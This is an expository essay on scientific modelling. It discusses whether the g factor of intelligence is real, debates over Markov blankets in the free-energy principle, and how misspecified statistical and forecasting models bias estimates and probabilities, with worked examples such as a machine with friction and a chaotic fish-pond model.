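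Data on development may be more useful. In the equations, a child's final levels don't depend on the starting levels, which would explain why a 1949 study found almost no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 adolescents and young adults twice and found that those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. This is what mutual help predicts, although an observational study can't rule out an outside cause of both gains.

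### What g's predictions show

Defenders of g reply that it predicts things outside the tests. According to Deary and colleagues, researchers have reported correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence scores at about age 11 and national exam results at 16. People who score 15 IQ points higher in youth have a 20–25% lower risk of dying over the following decades. The g factors from two different sets of tests also correlate highly. Using data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports correlations of at least 0.41 between g and tests not used to calculate it.

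This evidence refutes the idea that g is a mere artefact of the tests or the statistics. It doesn't show that g is a single cause, because the rival models predict the same results. Suppose success in some job draws on a random half of Thomson's bonds. Test A, which uses 81% of the bonds, will then correlate with success at √(0.81 × 0.5), or 0.64, and test D, which uses 36%, will correlate at 0.42. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes the same pattern in real data, where tests with higher g loadings generally predict school and work performance better. Bonds would produce this pattern too, although it is sometimes offered as support for g.

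Genetic evidence has a similar problem. Deary and colleagues report that one general factor explains about 58% of the genetic variation across seven tests. But if abilities help each other grow, a gene that directly raised only the limit for memory would also raise every other ability, and geneticists would find it correlated with all the tests.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that if the mutual-help model is right, g is an index like the Dow. Psychologists could then choose whichever combination of tests predicts best, but they would not find a gene or a brain area "for g". *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* is more critical of relying on prediction. It points out that doctors trust a column of mercury as a measure of blood pressure because they understand how the pressure moves the mercury, and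 that psychologists have no such theory of cognitive ability.

Deary and colleagues, who generally defend g, say the cause of the correlations is still a mystery. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, allow that a common cause, sampling and mutual help may all play a part. So an employer can reasonably use g to predict how well an applicant will learn a job, but a teacher who says a pupil does well on every test because she has a high g has so far only restated her scores.

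### Markov blankets and the free-energy principle

There is the same kind of dispute over the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed as a general account of brains and living things. Free energy here is a mathematical quantity that is never smaller than the "surprise" of an organism's sensory input, meaning how improbable that input is under a model of its causes. According to the principle, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were keeping this quantity low. To apply the principle, a scientist first has to specify what is inside the system and what is outside. Friston did this with an idea from statistics called a Markov blanket.

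A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, in the sense that anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about one side from the other:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Once a geneticist knows both parents' versions of a gene, for example, the grandparents' versions don't help predict which ones a child will inherit, and neither do a brother's (unless he is an identical twin). If the child has no children of her own, her parents are a Markov blanket, though they don't physically surround her. Leaving the mothers out of the geneticist's records changes what counts as a blanket, even though the family is the same. The father alone is not a blanket, because the brother's genes now carry information about the missing mother.

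Friston and his colleagues divide the Markov blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects the organism, and active states, through which the organism affects the world. In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) describe the brain as a system "enshrouded by a statistical boundary". Other writers have treated the blanket as a cell's membrane or an animal's skin, and used it to argue about where a mind ends.

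Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this conflates two ideas. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced it, and the supposed boundary in the world a "Friston blanket". They argue that Pearl blankets are well supported but settle few philosophical questions, while Friston blankets could settle more, but only with strong extra assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply. Mel Andrews, in *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021), argues that the free energy principle is mathematics that scientists can interpret in many ways, so only a particular interpretation can be true or false. Andrews considers it a category mistake to ask whether the bare principle is biologically realistic.

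Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish too sharply between using a Markov blanket as a tool and believing that it exists. They accept the danger of confusing the two but see a continuum between them. A cell membrane is plausibly near the realist end, since nearly everything that passes between the cell and its surroundings does go through it. But biologists know this from microscopes and chemistry, and didn't need the concept of a Markov blanket to learn it.

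In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022), Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston reply that the free-energy principle is a map of a special kind of territory, namely systems that themselves behave like maps of their surroundings. On their view, a scientist who writes that a cell "infers" what is outside it is describing the cell as if it were making inferences, and hasn't confused the model with the cell. They say that calling this a map-territory fallacy is itself a fallacy.

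That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all talk of models inside organisms is confused. It doesn't answer Bruineberg and colleagues, who asked what justifies moving from a separation between variables to a boundary between things. An "as if" description can't justify that move, because a scientist can give one without believing the boundary exists.

The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, who had co-written a 2018 paper on "the Markov blankets of life", is more cautious in his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025). He holds that most models mix parts that represent the world with idealized parts, which are tools that don't represent anything and are neither true nor false of the world. In *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, he illustrates this with the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics, which assumes random mating, no selection and an infinitely large population. Under these assumptions, the proportions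 of different versions of a gene never change. If 60% of the copies are of one version, 36% of individuals will have two copies of it, 48% one and 16% none, generation after generation. Kirchhoff says that assuming an infinite population simply removes the effects of chance, so that biologists can attribute any departure from these figures to selection, non-random mating and so on. He applies similar reasoning to the free-energy principle.

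The philosopher Zoe Drayson asks how biologists could learn about real populations from an assumption that doesn't represent them. Kirchhoff answers that they can reason conditionally, working out what the proportions would be if the assumptions held. This works, but a biologist still has to know how far a real population is from the infinite one. In a population of 100, chance alone typically shifts a 60% share by three or four percentage points in a generation, so a change of that size is no evidence of selection. In a population of a million, the typical shift is about 0.03 points. Biologists have to do this calculation before they rely on the assumption of infinite size, whether it is false, as most philosophers would say, or neither true nor false.

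### What people think models are

These are disputes among specialists, who know that a model is not its target. To find out what other people think, Lorraine Grosslight and colleagues (1991) interviewed 33 seventh-graders of mixed ability, 22 eleventh-graders from honours classes and four experts. They asked what models are for and whether things such as a toy aeroplane and a subway map counted as models, then sorted the answers into three levels. At the lowest level, people see models as toys or copies of real things. At the middle level, they realise that someone made the model for a purpose and left things out, but they still judge it by how well it matches the real thing. At the highest level, they see that scientists use a model to test ideas and can change or discard it.

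About two-thirds of the seventh-graders were at the lowest level, compared with under a quarter of the eleventh-graders. All four experts reached the highest level, but no student did. The samples were small, and a child who has just been shown a toy aeroplane may be thinking of the everyday meaning of "model".

Later researchers used larger samples and got more mixed results. David Treagust and colleagues (2002) surveyed 228 Australian secondary students. Many agreed that a model should be an exact replica, but most also accepted that scientists change their models when they find new evidence. Teachers don't always understand models more fully. Jan van Driel and Nico Verloop (1999) surveyed experienced science teachers in the Netherlands, who generally described a model as a simplified representation of reality but rarely mentioned using one to make predictions.

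None of these studies tested whether people who define "model" well also avoid reification. Spearman could presumably have defined a model well enough to pass Grosslight's interview. His mistake, if he made one, was to infer a cause from a pattern that other causes could also have produced, and someone who can define a model correctly can still make that mistake.

### Atoms

Sometimes a part of a model turns out to exist. In the early nineteenth century, John Dalton used atoms to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight. Chemists found atoms useful, but at the end of the century some eminent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach, still regarded them as a convenient fiction. Their doubts were reasonable, because chemists had inferred atoms from the same kind of data that atoms were supposed to explain.

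The evidence that changed most minds came from somewhere else. Tiny grains suspended in water jiggle about constantly, and in 1905 Albert Einstein worked out how far they should drift if water molecules are knocking them around. The average squared distance along one direction after a time t is

RTt / (3πηaN)

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity of the water and a the radius of the grain. N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole. Einstein calculated that a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across should drift about six times its own width in a minute. An experimenter with a microscope can measure everything in the formula except N, and so can work out N.

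The French physicist Jean Perrin did this, and also calculated N from how grains thin out with height in a column of water. In 1913 he listed thirteen values for N from different phenomena, including the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and the helium given off by radium. They all fell between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³ (the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³). If atoms were only a summary of how chemicals combine, it would be an astonishing coincidence for the colour of the sky and the jiggling of grains in water to give nearly the same count of them. Ostwald had already changed his mind by 1909.

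Perrin's results supported only part of Dalton's model. Dalton had thought atoms were indivisible, but J. J. Thomson's experiments on the electron in 1897 had already suggested that they have parts. The agreement over N showed that matter comes in units of a particular number and size, but it revealed little about their internal structure.

Nobody has found similar evidence for g. The evidence would have to be something like a property of the brain that neuroscientists could measure without giving anyone a test and that accounted for the correlations between the tests. Brain size is one of the older candidates, but Tredoux puts its correlation with intelligence at only about 0.4 in adults, which leaves 84% of the variation in intelligence unexplained.

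## What happens when data are fitted to a wrong model

Perrin could get Avogadro's number from drifting grains because Einstein's formula describes them very accurately. If the formula had left out something important, Perrin would still have got a number, and more careful measurements would have made it more precise, but it wouldn't have been the number of molecules in a mole. Scientists often have to get the value of something real from equations that aren't quite right.

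A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a model misspecified if the data came from none of these distributions. Fitting a misspecified model still picks out one of them.

### The closest member of the family

The usual method of fitting, maximum likelihood, chooses the setting that makes the observed data most probable. With enough data, this is the setting whose distribution is closest to the real one, if "closest" means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose outcome y really has probability g(y), and the model with setting θ gives it probability p(y; θ). The divergence is

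KL = Σ g(y) log [g(y) / p(y; θ)]

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the real probability to the model's probability, with each outcome weighted by its real probability. It is zero if the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Since θ appears only in p, minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the average log probability of the data, which is what maximum likelihood does.

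Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a statistician is sure that the figure is either 25% or 75%. The divergence is 0.274 for 25% and 0.054 for 75%, so 75% is closer. She starts by thinking the two equally likely and updates by Bayes's rule. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds in favour of 75% are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is almost certain of a false figure because she ruled out the true one at the start.

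The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under some technical conditions, Bayesian belief concentrates on the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the truth. As *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) notes, the result assumes that one member is closer than all the others. If the coin is fair and the model allows only a 25% or 75% chance of heads, the two values are equally close to the truth, and the odds between them depend on how many more heads than tails have come up. After 100 tosses the difference is typically about ten, which makes the odds about 59,000 to one. Two statisticians who toss the same coin separately could each become nearly certain, one of 25% and the other of 75%.

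### A machine with friction

In the coin example the false assumption is easy to spot. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, describes a more realistic case, which he studied with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir. An imaginary machine turns effort x into work y. The model is a straight line,

y = βx

where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. Its true value is 0.65. But friction takes a growing share of the effort, so the machine really follows

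y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The work falls short of 0.65x by about 5% when x is 1 and by 17% when x is 4. β still has a definite meaning for the real machine, because it is the slope of the real curve at zero effort.

O'Hagan fitted the straight line to noisy readings spread evenly over three ranges of effort. The table gives his estimates of β, with their standard deviations in brackets.

| Readings | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
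|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the true value is 3.0 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 readings and 6.6 with 91, because the standard deviation shrinks by more than half while the estimate hardly changes. With 91 readings between 2 and 6, the true value is 17 standard deviations from the estimate. The one estimate near 0.65 was close by chance, and taking more readings over the same range moved it away again.

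The bottom row follows from the divergence. If the readings scatter around the curve in a bell shape with the same spread everywhere, the closest line is the one with the smallest average squared gap from the curve. Its slope is the average of y/x, weighted by x². That ratio falls from 0.65 at zero effort to 0.54 at an effort of 4 and 0.50 at 6, so the estimate is always too low, and it gets lower as readings are taken at higher effort. Two experimenters who each took 91 readings of the same machine, one between 0.1 and 4 and the other between 2 and 6, would get estimates three standard deviations apart.

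They might not suspect the model, either. Between 0 and 4, the best line is always within 0.1 of the real curve, while the standard deviations in the table imply that single readings scatter by roughly 0.25. O'Hagan remarks that even with this simple machine, it takes a lot of data to see any curvature.

The wrong β predicts the machine's output better than the true one does. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work. The line with slope 0.565 predicts 2.26, and the line with the true slope predicts 2.60. O'Hagan therefore distinguishes tuning parameters, which people adjust only to make a model fit, from physical parameters, whose real values they want to know. An engineer can properly use 0.565 as a tuning parameter, but she would be wrong to report it as the machine's efficiency without friction.

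With a wrong model, getting one quantity right can also mean getting another wrong. O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. He fitted its temperature with an equation that has the wrong cooling curve. With 91 readings between times 0.1 and 1, the estimated initial heating rate was 10.57 (the true value was 10), but the estimated peak temperature was 19.4 (the true value was 12.2). Readings between 0.4 and 4 gave a much better peak, 11.9, but a worse heating rate, 12.8, so someone who checked only the peak would have trusted the worse estimate of the heating rate.

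### Adding a term for the model's error

In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a remedy that many scientists now use. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, they fit a model's parameters while allowing for the possibility that even the best-fitting model is inadequate. For the simple machine, this means writing each reading as

reading = βx + δ(x) + measurement error

The function δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the gap between the real machine and the line at its true slope. It is unknown, so the statistician gives it a probability distribution too. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process, which spreads probability over curves that are smooth and as likely to lie above zero as below it. The statistician then uses the readings to update the distributions of β and δ together.

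This greatly improves predictions within the range of the data. When O'Hagan applied it to readings for efforts between 0 and 4, the prediction for an effort of 1.5 became more accurate as the readings accumulated. The uncertainty about β became much larger and no longer shrank around a wrong value. But the estimates of β still missed 0.65, and extra readings didn't improve the prediction for an effort of 6, because they contained no information about the discrepancy there.

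The estimates missed because the readings depend only on the sum of βx and δ(x). At an effort of 4, a β of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives 2.17 units of work, and so does a β of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.17. A change in β can be offset by a change in δ at every level of effort, so even unlimited readings can't separate the two. The estimate of β therefore depends on the assumptions about δ. A distribution centred on zero that makes small discrepancies more probable also favours lines that run through the middle of the data, which gave the wrong answer in the first place.

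A discrepancy term doesn't correct a parameter by itself. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) advises adding one when the leftover errors form a smooth pattern, to help prevent biased parameters. But with the simple machine, an experimenter might not see the pattern, and the term helps with β only if she also knows something about the discrepancy's shape. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) similarly concludes from Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's work that the bias shrinks only if the analyst knows the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

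Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan improved their estimates of β by imposing four constraints:

- δ(0) = 0, because a machine does no work without effort.
- The slope of δ is zero at x = 0, because friction is negligible at very low effort.
- The slope of δ is negative at x = 0.5, because the losses grow with effort.
- The slope of δ is negative at x = 1.5, for the same reason.

The second constraint makes β recoverable in principle, because it implies that the real curve starts out with slope β. An engineer knows this from the physics of friction and couldn't have learned it by fitting the line to her readings. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, agree that constraints like these work well here but point out that scientists seldom know the slope of an unknown error.

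Li and Xiong also show how a little outside knowledge can improve an estimate from a wrong model. They simulated a ball that starts falling at 1 metre per second in air thick enough to keep it below about 7 metres per second, with gravity set at exactly 10 metres per second squared. Fitting the vacuum formula to the first second of the fall by least squares gives 7.41 for gravity. If the analyst allows for errors in the formula but assumes that they average zero over the whole second, the estimate is 7.76. If she assumes instead that they average zero over the first half-second, when the ball is still slow and air matters less, it is 8.94. She gets exactly 10 only if she knows that air resistance leaves the ball an average of 0.374 metres higher than it would be in a vacuum, which she can know only if the air resistance has already been measured.

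In more complicated models, scientists can get some of this knowledge from the model itself. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) recommends deliberately changing a simulator's simplifications and measuring how much the output changes. For example, scientists can let a fixed parameter drift over time, solve the equations on a finer grid, or add a little noise at each step. The paper calls the error measured by these experiments internal discrepancy. It calls the rest external discrepancy, which comes from processes missing from the simulator and has to be estimated by expert judgement. In a simulator of the simple machine, the error from ignoring friction would be external if the programmer had never thought of friction.

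### Standard errors that don't assume the line is true

Often the slope has no known physical meaning. No law of nature determines, for example, how many more homeless people a Los Angeles neighbourhood will have for each extra percentage point of industrial buildings. In such cases Buja and colleagues define what is being estimated as the slope of the best linear approximation, the line with the smallest average squared error over the whole population. This line exists whatever the shape of the real relation.

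They also explain that the fitted slope is an average of the slopes between every pair of data points, with more weight given to pairs that are far apart in x. If the real relation is a curve, this average depends on where the x values lie, as it did for the simple machine. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary study of income and education in which men and women follow the same curve but have different amounts of schooling. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will get different slopes, so education will seem to pay off differently for men and women even though only their amount of schooling differs.

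The standard error needs to change as well. For a line through the origin, the fitted slope is Σxy/Σx², and its usual standard error is

√(σ² / Σx²)

where σ² is the average squared distance of the readings from the line. In 1980 the economist Halbert White showed how to do without this formula's two assumptions, that the line is right and that the scatter is even. His standard error is

√(Σx²r² / (Σx²)²)

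where r is each reading's own distance from the line. A single squared distance is a very poor estimate of the scatter at that point, but averaging over many points makes the total reliable. With several explanatory variables, the formula has one matrix in the middle and the same matrix on both sides of it, so statisticians call it the sandwich estimator. White's formula remains valid when the real relation is curved because r includes the gap between the line and the curve. A new sample would have different x values, fall on different parts of the curve, and so give a somewhat different slope even without any noise.

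For example, suppose there are 100 readings, half at x = 1 and half at x = 3. If they typically lie 1 unit from the line at x = 1 and 2 units from it at x = 3, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.071 and the sandwich gives 0.086. If the larger scatter is at x = 1 instead, the usual formula still gives 0.071 but the sandwich gives 0.051. The readings at x = 3 influence the slope more, so scatter there matters more, and the usual formula does not account for this.

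Both kinds of error appear in the Los Angeles data. The sandwich estimator raises the standard error for industrial buildings from 0.32 to 0.59, so their t-value (the effect divided by its standard error) falls from 2.8 to about 1.5. The t-value for commercial buildings falls from 2.7 to 1.9. For median income, the standard error drops from 0.19 to 0.11, and the t-value moves from −1.0 to −1.7. As a check, Buja and colleagues drew 505 tracts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and refitted the line. They did this 100,000 times, and the slopes varied by about as much as the sandwich standard errors predict.

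For the simple machine, a sandwich standard error would give a valid confidence interval for 0.565, the slope of the best line between 0.1 and 4. It would not make the interval contain 0.65, so a physicist who wants the slope at zero effort would still need outside knowledge.

### Whether to improve the model first

Other statisticians published responses to these proposals, and Buja, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2019) replied in *Models as Approximations*. Anthony Davison and two colleagues objected most strongly. They said the proposals went against at least a century of practice, in which a statistician explores the data, fits a model, checks it and fixes any faults found, after which only errors too small to detect easily should remain.

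Buja and colleagues answer, much as Chatfield had argued, that an analyst who chooses a model after looking at the data will be too confident in it. An analyst who sees a curve can transform a variable, add a squared term or drop some outliers, but she might have chosen differently with a different sample. They call the policy of always repairing the model "a recipe for reproducibility disasters". They add that researchers increasingly commit to an analysis before seeing the data, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the best result, and must then keep their model even if it turns out to be wrong.

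Davison and his colleagues also tested Buja and colleagues' check for unreliable standard errors on simulated data. Although the data had a curved relation or uneven scatter, the check flagged a problem only about 7% of the time, close to the 5% expected when nothing is wrong. The check is meant to detect faults that distort the standard error, and Buja and colleagues calculated that these faults put the usual standard errors off by only 2% and 4.5%.

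An analyst who can see that a relation is U-shaped shouldn't report a straight line just because its standard error is valid. Switching to a curve after seeing the data can make her overconfident, but if she has enough data, she can avoid this by using one half to choose the model and the other half to fit it.

The most serious problem seems to be that the best linear approximation can give an effect the wrong sign, as David Whitney, Ali Shojaie and Marco Carone showed with a constructed example. Something similar could happen with a drug that helps patients of every age, if doctors give larger doses to the very young and the very old, who also do worse for other reasons. Adjusting for age with a straight line removes almost none of this difference in risk, because the risk rises at both ends of the age range. The drug will look harmful, and a sandwich standard error will correctly show that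 the slope is not due to sampling error.

Buja and colleagues accept that such an analysis is faulty. They reply that an analyst could detect the problem by giving extra weight to different parts of the data and watching the slope change, though this gets harder as the number of variables to adjust for grows. Alessandro Rinaldo, Ryan Tibshirani and Larry Wasserman asked more generally whether practitioners can interpret the parameters of a best approximation. Buja and colleagues answer that the slope can be read as an average of the slopes between pairs of data points. That explains what the number is, but in this case it would still mislead a doctor who needs to know what the drug does to decide whether to prescribe it.

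### Bayesian methods for wrong models

Bayesian methods have the same problem with standard errors. According to Jewson, Bayesian uncertainty in a large sample matches the usual formula rather than the sandwich formula, even when the model is wrong. A 95% interval may then contain the closest parameter value much less than 95% of the time. More data reduces the influence of starting beliefs, but generally not the effect of a wrong model.

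One response is to let the data count for less. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the probability of each parameter value is proportional to its starting probability times the likelihood, which is the probability it gives the data. In the modified version, the likelihood is raised to a power w, called the learning rate:

new belief ∝ starting belief × likelihoodʷ

Setting w to 1/4 makes four readings count as one, which roughly doubles the standard deviation if the starting beliefs are vague. For the simple machine with 91 readings between 0.1 and 4, this would put the true value 3.3 standard deviations from the estimate instead of 6.6. But if w stays fixed as the readings accumulate, belief will still converge on 0.565. Jewson also notes that a single learning rate cannot correct several parameters at once. In the Los Angeles data, the standard error for industrial buildings needs to rise by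 84% and the one for income to fall by 42%.

Another response is to change what "closest" means. Kullback-Leibler divergence heavily penalises a model for giving a very low probability to something that happens, so one bad reading can move the estimate a long way. If 99 readings average 0 and someone records the hundredth as 100 by mistake, the centre of the best-fitting bell curve of fixed width moves from 0 to 1. Jewson reviews methods that replace the likelihood with a measure less sensitive to outliers. They rest on a 2016 argument by Pier Giovanni Bissiri and colleagues, who showed that Bayes's rule can be justified as a compromise between staying close to the starting beliefs and fitting the data well. This justification doesn't require a true model, and it allows other measures of fit. But when the model is wrong, different measures lead to different parameter values even with unlimited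 data, so the analyst has to choose which measure to use.

*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) questions whether anyone should settle on the closest value. In Berk's theorem, the statistician never considers that the truth might lie outside her family of models. If she does consider this, her belief converges on the closest value only if she keeps assuming that the model's error is as small as it could be, even after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong. The paper proposes confidence intervals that widen as the conflict between model and data grows.

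The simple machine shows why this is sensible. If the line were right, low and high efforts would give the same β, but they give 0.605 and 0.529. An experimenter who sees this difference should report much more uncertainty than either standard deviation suggests. But an interval that covered only those two estimates would still miss the true value of 0.65, because friction lowers both.

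## Whether a nearly right model gives nearly right forecasts

O'Hagan's straight line gave the wrong efficiency for the machine with friction, but it predicted the machine's output fairly well within the range of the readings. Many forecasters likewise know that their equations are slightly wrong but expect their forecasts to be only slightly wrong too. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, call this assumption the closeness-to-goodness link, meaning that if a model is close enough to the truth, its predictions will be accurate enough to be useful. The assumption is riskier for forecasts over time, because the model's output for one day becomes its input for the next, so an error on the first day can grow over the following days.

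### Errors in the starting point

A small error in the starting values can make a forecast badly wrong even if the equations are perfect. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz once repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather by typing in numbers from a printout of the first run. His computer worked to six decimal places but his printer gave only three, so 0.506127 became 0.506. As *Bounded Responsibility and Bounded Ethics of Science and Technology* recounts, the second run turned out very differently from the first. Scientists call this sensitivity to starting values the butterfly effect, after a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

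Forecasters deal with the butterfly effect by running a model many times from slightly different starting points, all compatible with the measurements. If it rains on Thursday in 300 runs out of 1,000, they give a 30% chance of rain. When the equations are right and the starting points fairly reflect the measurement error, the ensemble of runs gives reliable probabilities even though no single run is reliable.

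Structural model error is a difference between the form of the equations and how the modeled system behaves, so no choice of parameters removes it. Running the same equations from more starting points doesn't remove it either, because every run contains the same error.

### The fish pond

Frigg and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary pond. Let r be the density of fish, as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster's model, known as the logistic map, gives the next week's density as

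4r(1 − r)

The true law is slightly different. Frigg and colleagues write it as a longer formula, but it simplifies to this: calculate y = 4r(1 − r) as before, and the next week's density is

y − 0.02y(1 − y)

The correction is largest when y is a half, and even then it is only 0.005. The table follows the pond for eight weeks from a density of 0.2. (The last column gives the model's results from a slightly lower starting density.)

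| Week | Model from 0.2 | True law from 0.2 | Gap | Model from 0.1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.005 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.004 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.272 | 0.017 | 0.272 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.032 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.660 | 0.075 | 0.659 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 | 0.075 | 0.899 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 | 0.256 | 0.364 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 | 0.529 | 0.926 |

By week 8 the model predicts that the pond is less than half full, but the pond is nearly at capacity. Under the logistic map, a small difference doubles each week on average. The first week's error was 0.0046, and doubling that seven times gives 0.59, close to the actual gap of 0.53.

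Using an ensemble of starting points didn't solve the problem. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 of them forward under both laws and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal bins. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but were almost completely separate after eight. A forecaster using the model would have confidently predicted the wrong densities and almost ruled out the right one. They then repeated the experiment with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions and measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At eight weeks, the model's probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the mismatch was about as bad as in the first experiment.

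Even the four-week forecasts that looked good were dangerous to bet on. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead and sets its odds from the model's probabilities. If the model gives a bin a 1% chance, a winning £1 bet pays £100. If the true chance is 5%, the casino loses £4 on average for every £1 staked. Nine gamblers each started with £1,000 and bet a tenth of their money at a time. One, for example, bet only on bins with a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. The gamblers knew nothing the casino didn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their original money and the other two were broke. In further runs from the 2,048 starting distributions, a casino with £1 million never lasted more than 40 rounds.

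The casino could protect itself by never pricing an event as less likely than 20%, even when the model gives a lower probability. But a winning bet would then pay at most five times the stake, so someone who bet £1 on each of the 32 bins would get back at most £5. These odds are safe for the casino because they use very little of the model's forecast.

How badly an ensemble fails also depends on how precisely the forecaster knows the starting density. In the last column of the table, the model starts at 0.1981 and stays within 0.006 of the true densities for all eight weeks. If she can measure the density only to within 0.002, her ensemble will include starting points like this one, and the two distributions can't separate completely. In this example, structural error does the most harm when she knows the starting point more precisely than she knows the law. She could compensate by spreading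 out her starting points, but without knowing the true law she wouldn't know how far to spread them.

### The hawkmoth effect

In 2013 Erica Thompson coined the name "hawkmoth effect" for cases where a small change to a model's equations leads to a large change in its forecasts, the structural counterpart of the butterfly effect. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, called model imperfection a "poison pill". In 2014 they claimed that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model (one whose outputs aren't proportional to its inputs) compromises its ability to give probabilities people can act on.

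One imaginary pond can't establish that, so they appealed to a mathematical property called structural stability, which Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin first studied systematically in 1937. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations leave the overall pattern of its trajectories the same. In the modern definition, a rule f is structurally stable if every rule g close enough to it can be matched to it by some h, a continuous and reversible stretching of the range of states, such that

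h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. In other words, taking a step under f and then stretching leads to the same place as stretching first and then taking a step under g.

A pendulum without friction is not structurally stable. It swings for ever, but the slightest friction eventually brings it to rest, and no stretching turns an endless swing into one that dies away.

In two dimensions, any smooth system that isn't structurally stable has structurally stable systems arbitrarily close to it. But in 1966 the American mathematician Stephen Smale showed that in higher dimensions, whole regions of systems contain no structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues concluded that scientists should presume a nonlinear model lacks structural stability, and that anyone who wants to predict with it should have to show otherwise. They admitted that this was a plausibility argument and that they knew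 of no proof that forecasts from such systems must diverge.

### What follows from a lack of structural stability

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, objected to this general argument and to its use against climate models. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, then examined the mathematics. They point out that a system lacks structural stability if, however small a change to its equations we allow, at least one change of that size gives a different pattern of trajectories. We can't infer from this how many small changes do so, or how far and how fast the forecasts drift. The butterfly effect, as people usually understand it, is a much stronger condition, because it means that almost every nearby starting point leads to a very different future and that the gap grows exponentially.

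If friction takes 0.1% off the width of each swing of a pendulum, a forecast that ignores friction will be only about 1% out after ten swings, but its long-run pattern will be completely wrong. Nabergall and colleagues give the example of the solar system, whose motions astronomers predict extremely well with models that aren't structurally stable.

They also deny that Smale's theorem shows how common such systems are. The theorem is about which systems lie close to which others, and this kind of closeness doesn't determine probability. For example, there is a fraction between any two points on the number line, yet a number picked at random from the line has zero probability of being a fraction.

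Matching patterns don't guarantee good forecasts either. The standard definition of structural stability covers only rules that can be run backwards, and Nabergall and colleagues note that this excludes the logistic map, because densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. But the two pond laws can still be matched by a stretching that turns every trajectory of the true law into a trajectory of the model and moves a starting density of 0.2 to about 0.1981. The patterns are therefore the same, yet forecasts from the same starting density separate within eight weeks. Structural stability seems to be the wrong test, because forecasts can fail when the patterns match and succeed when they don't.

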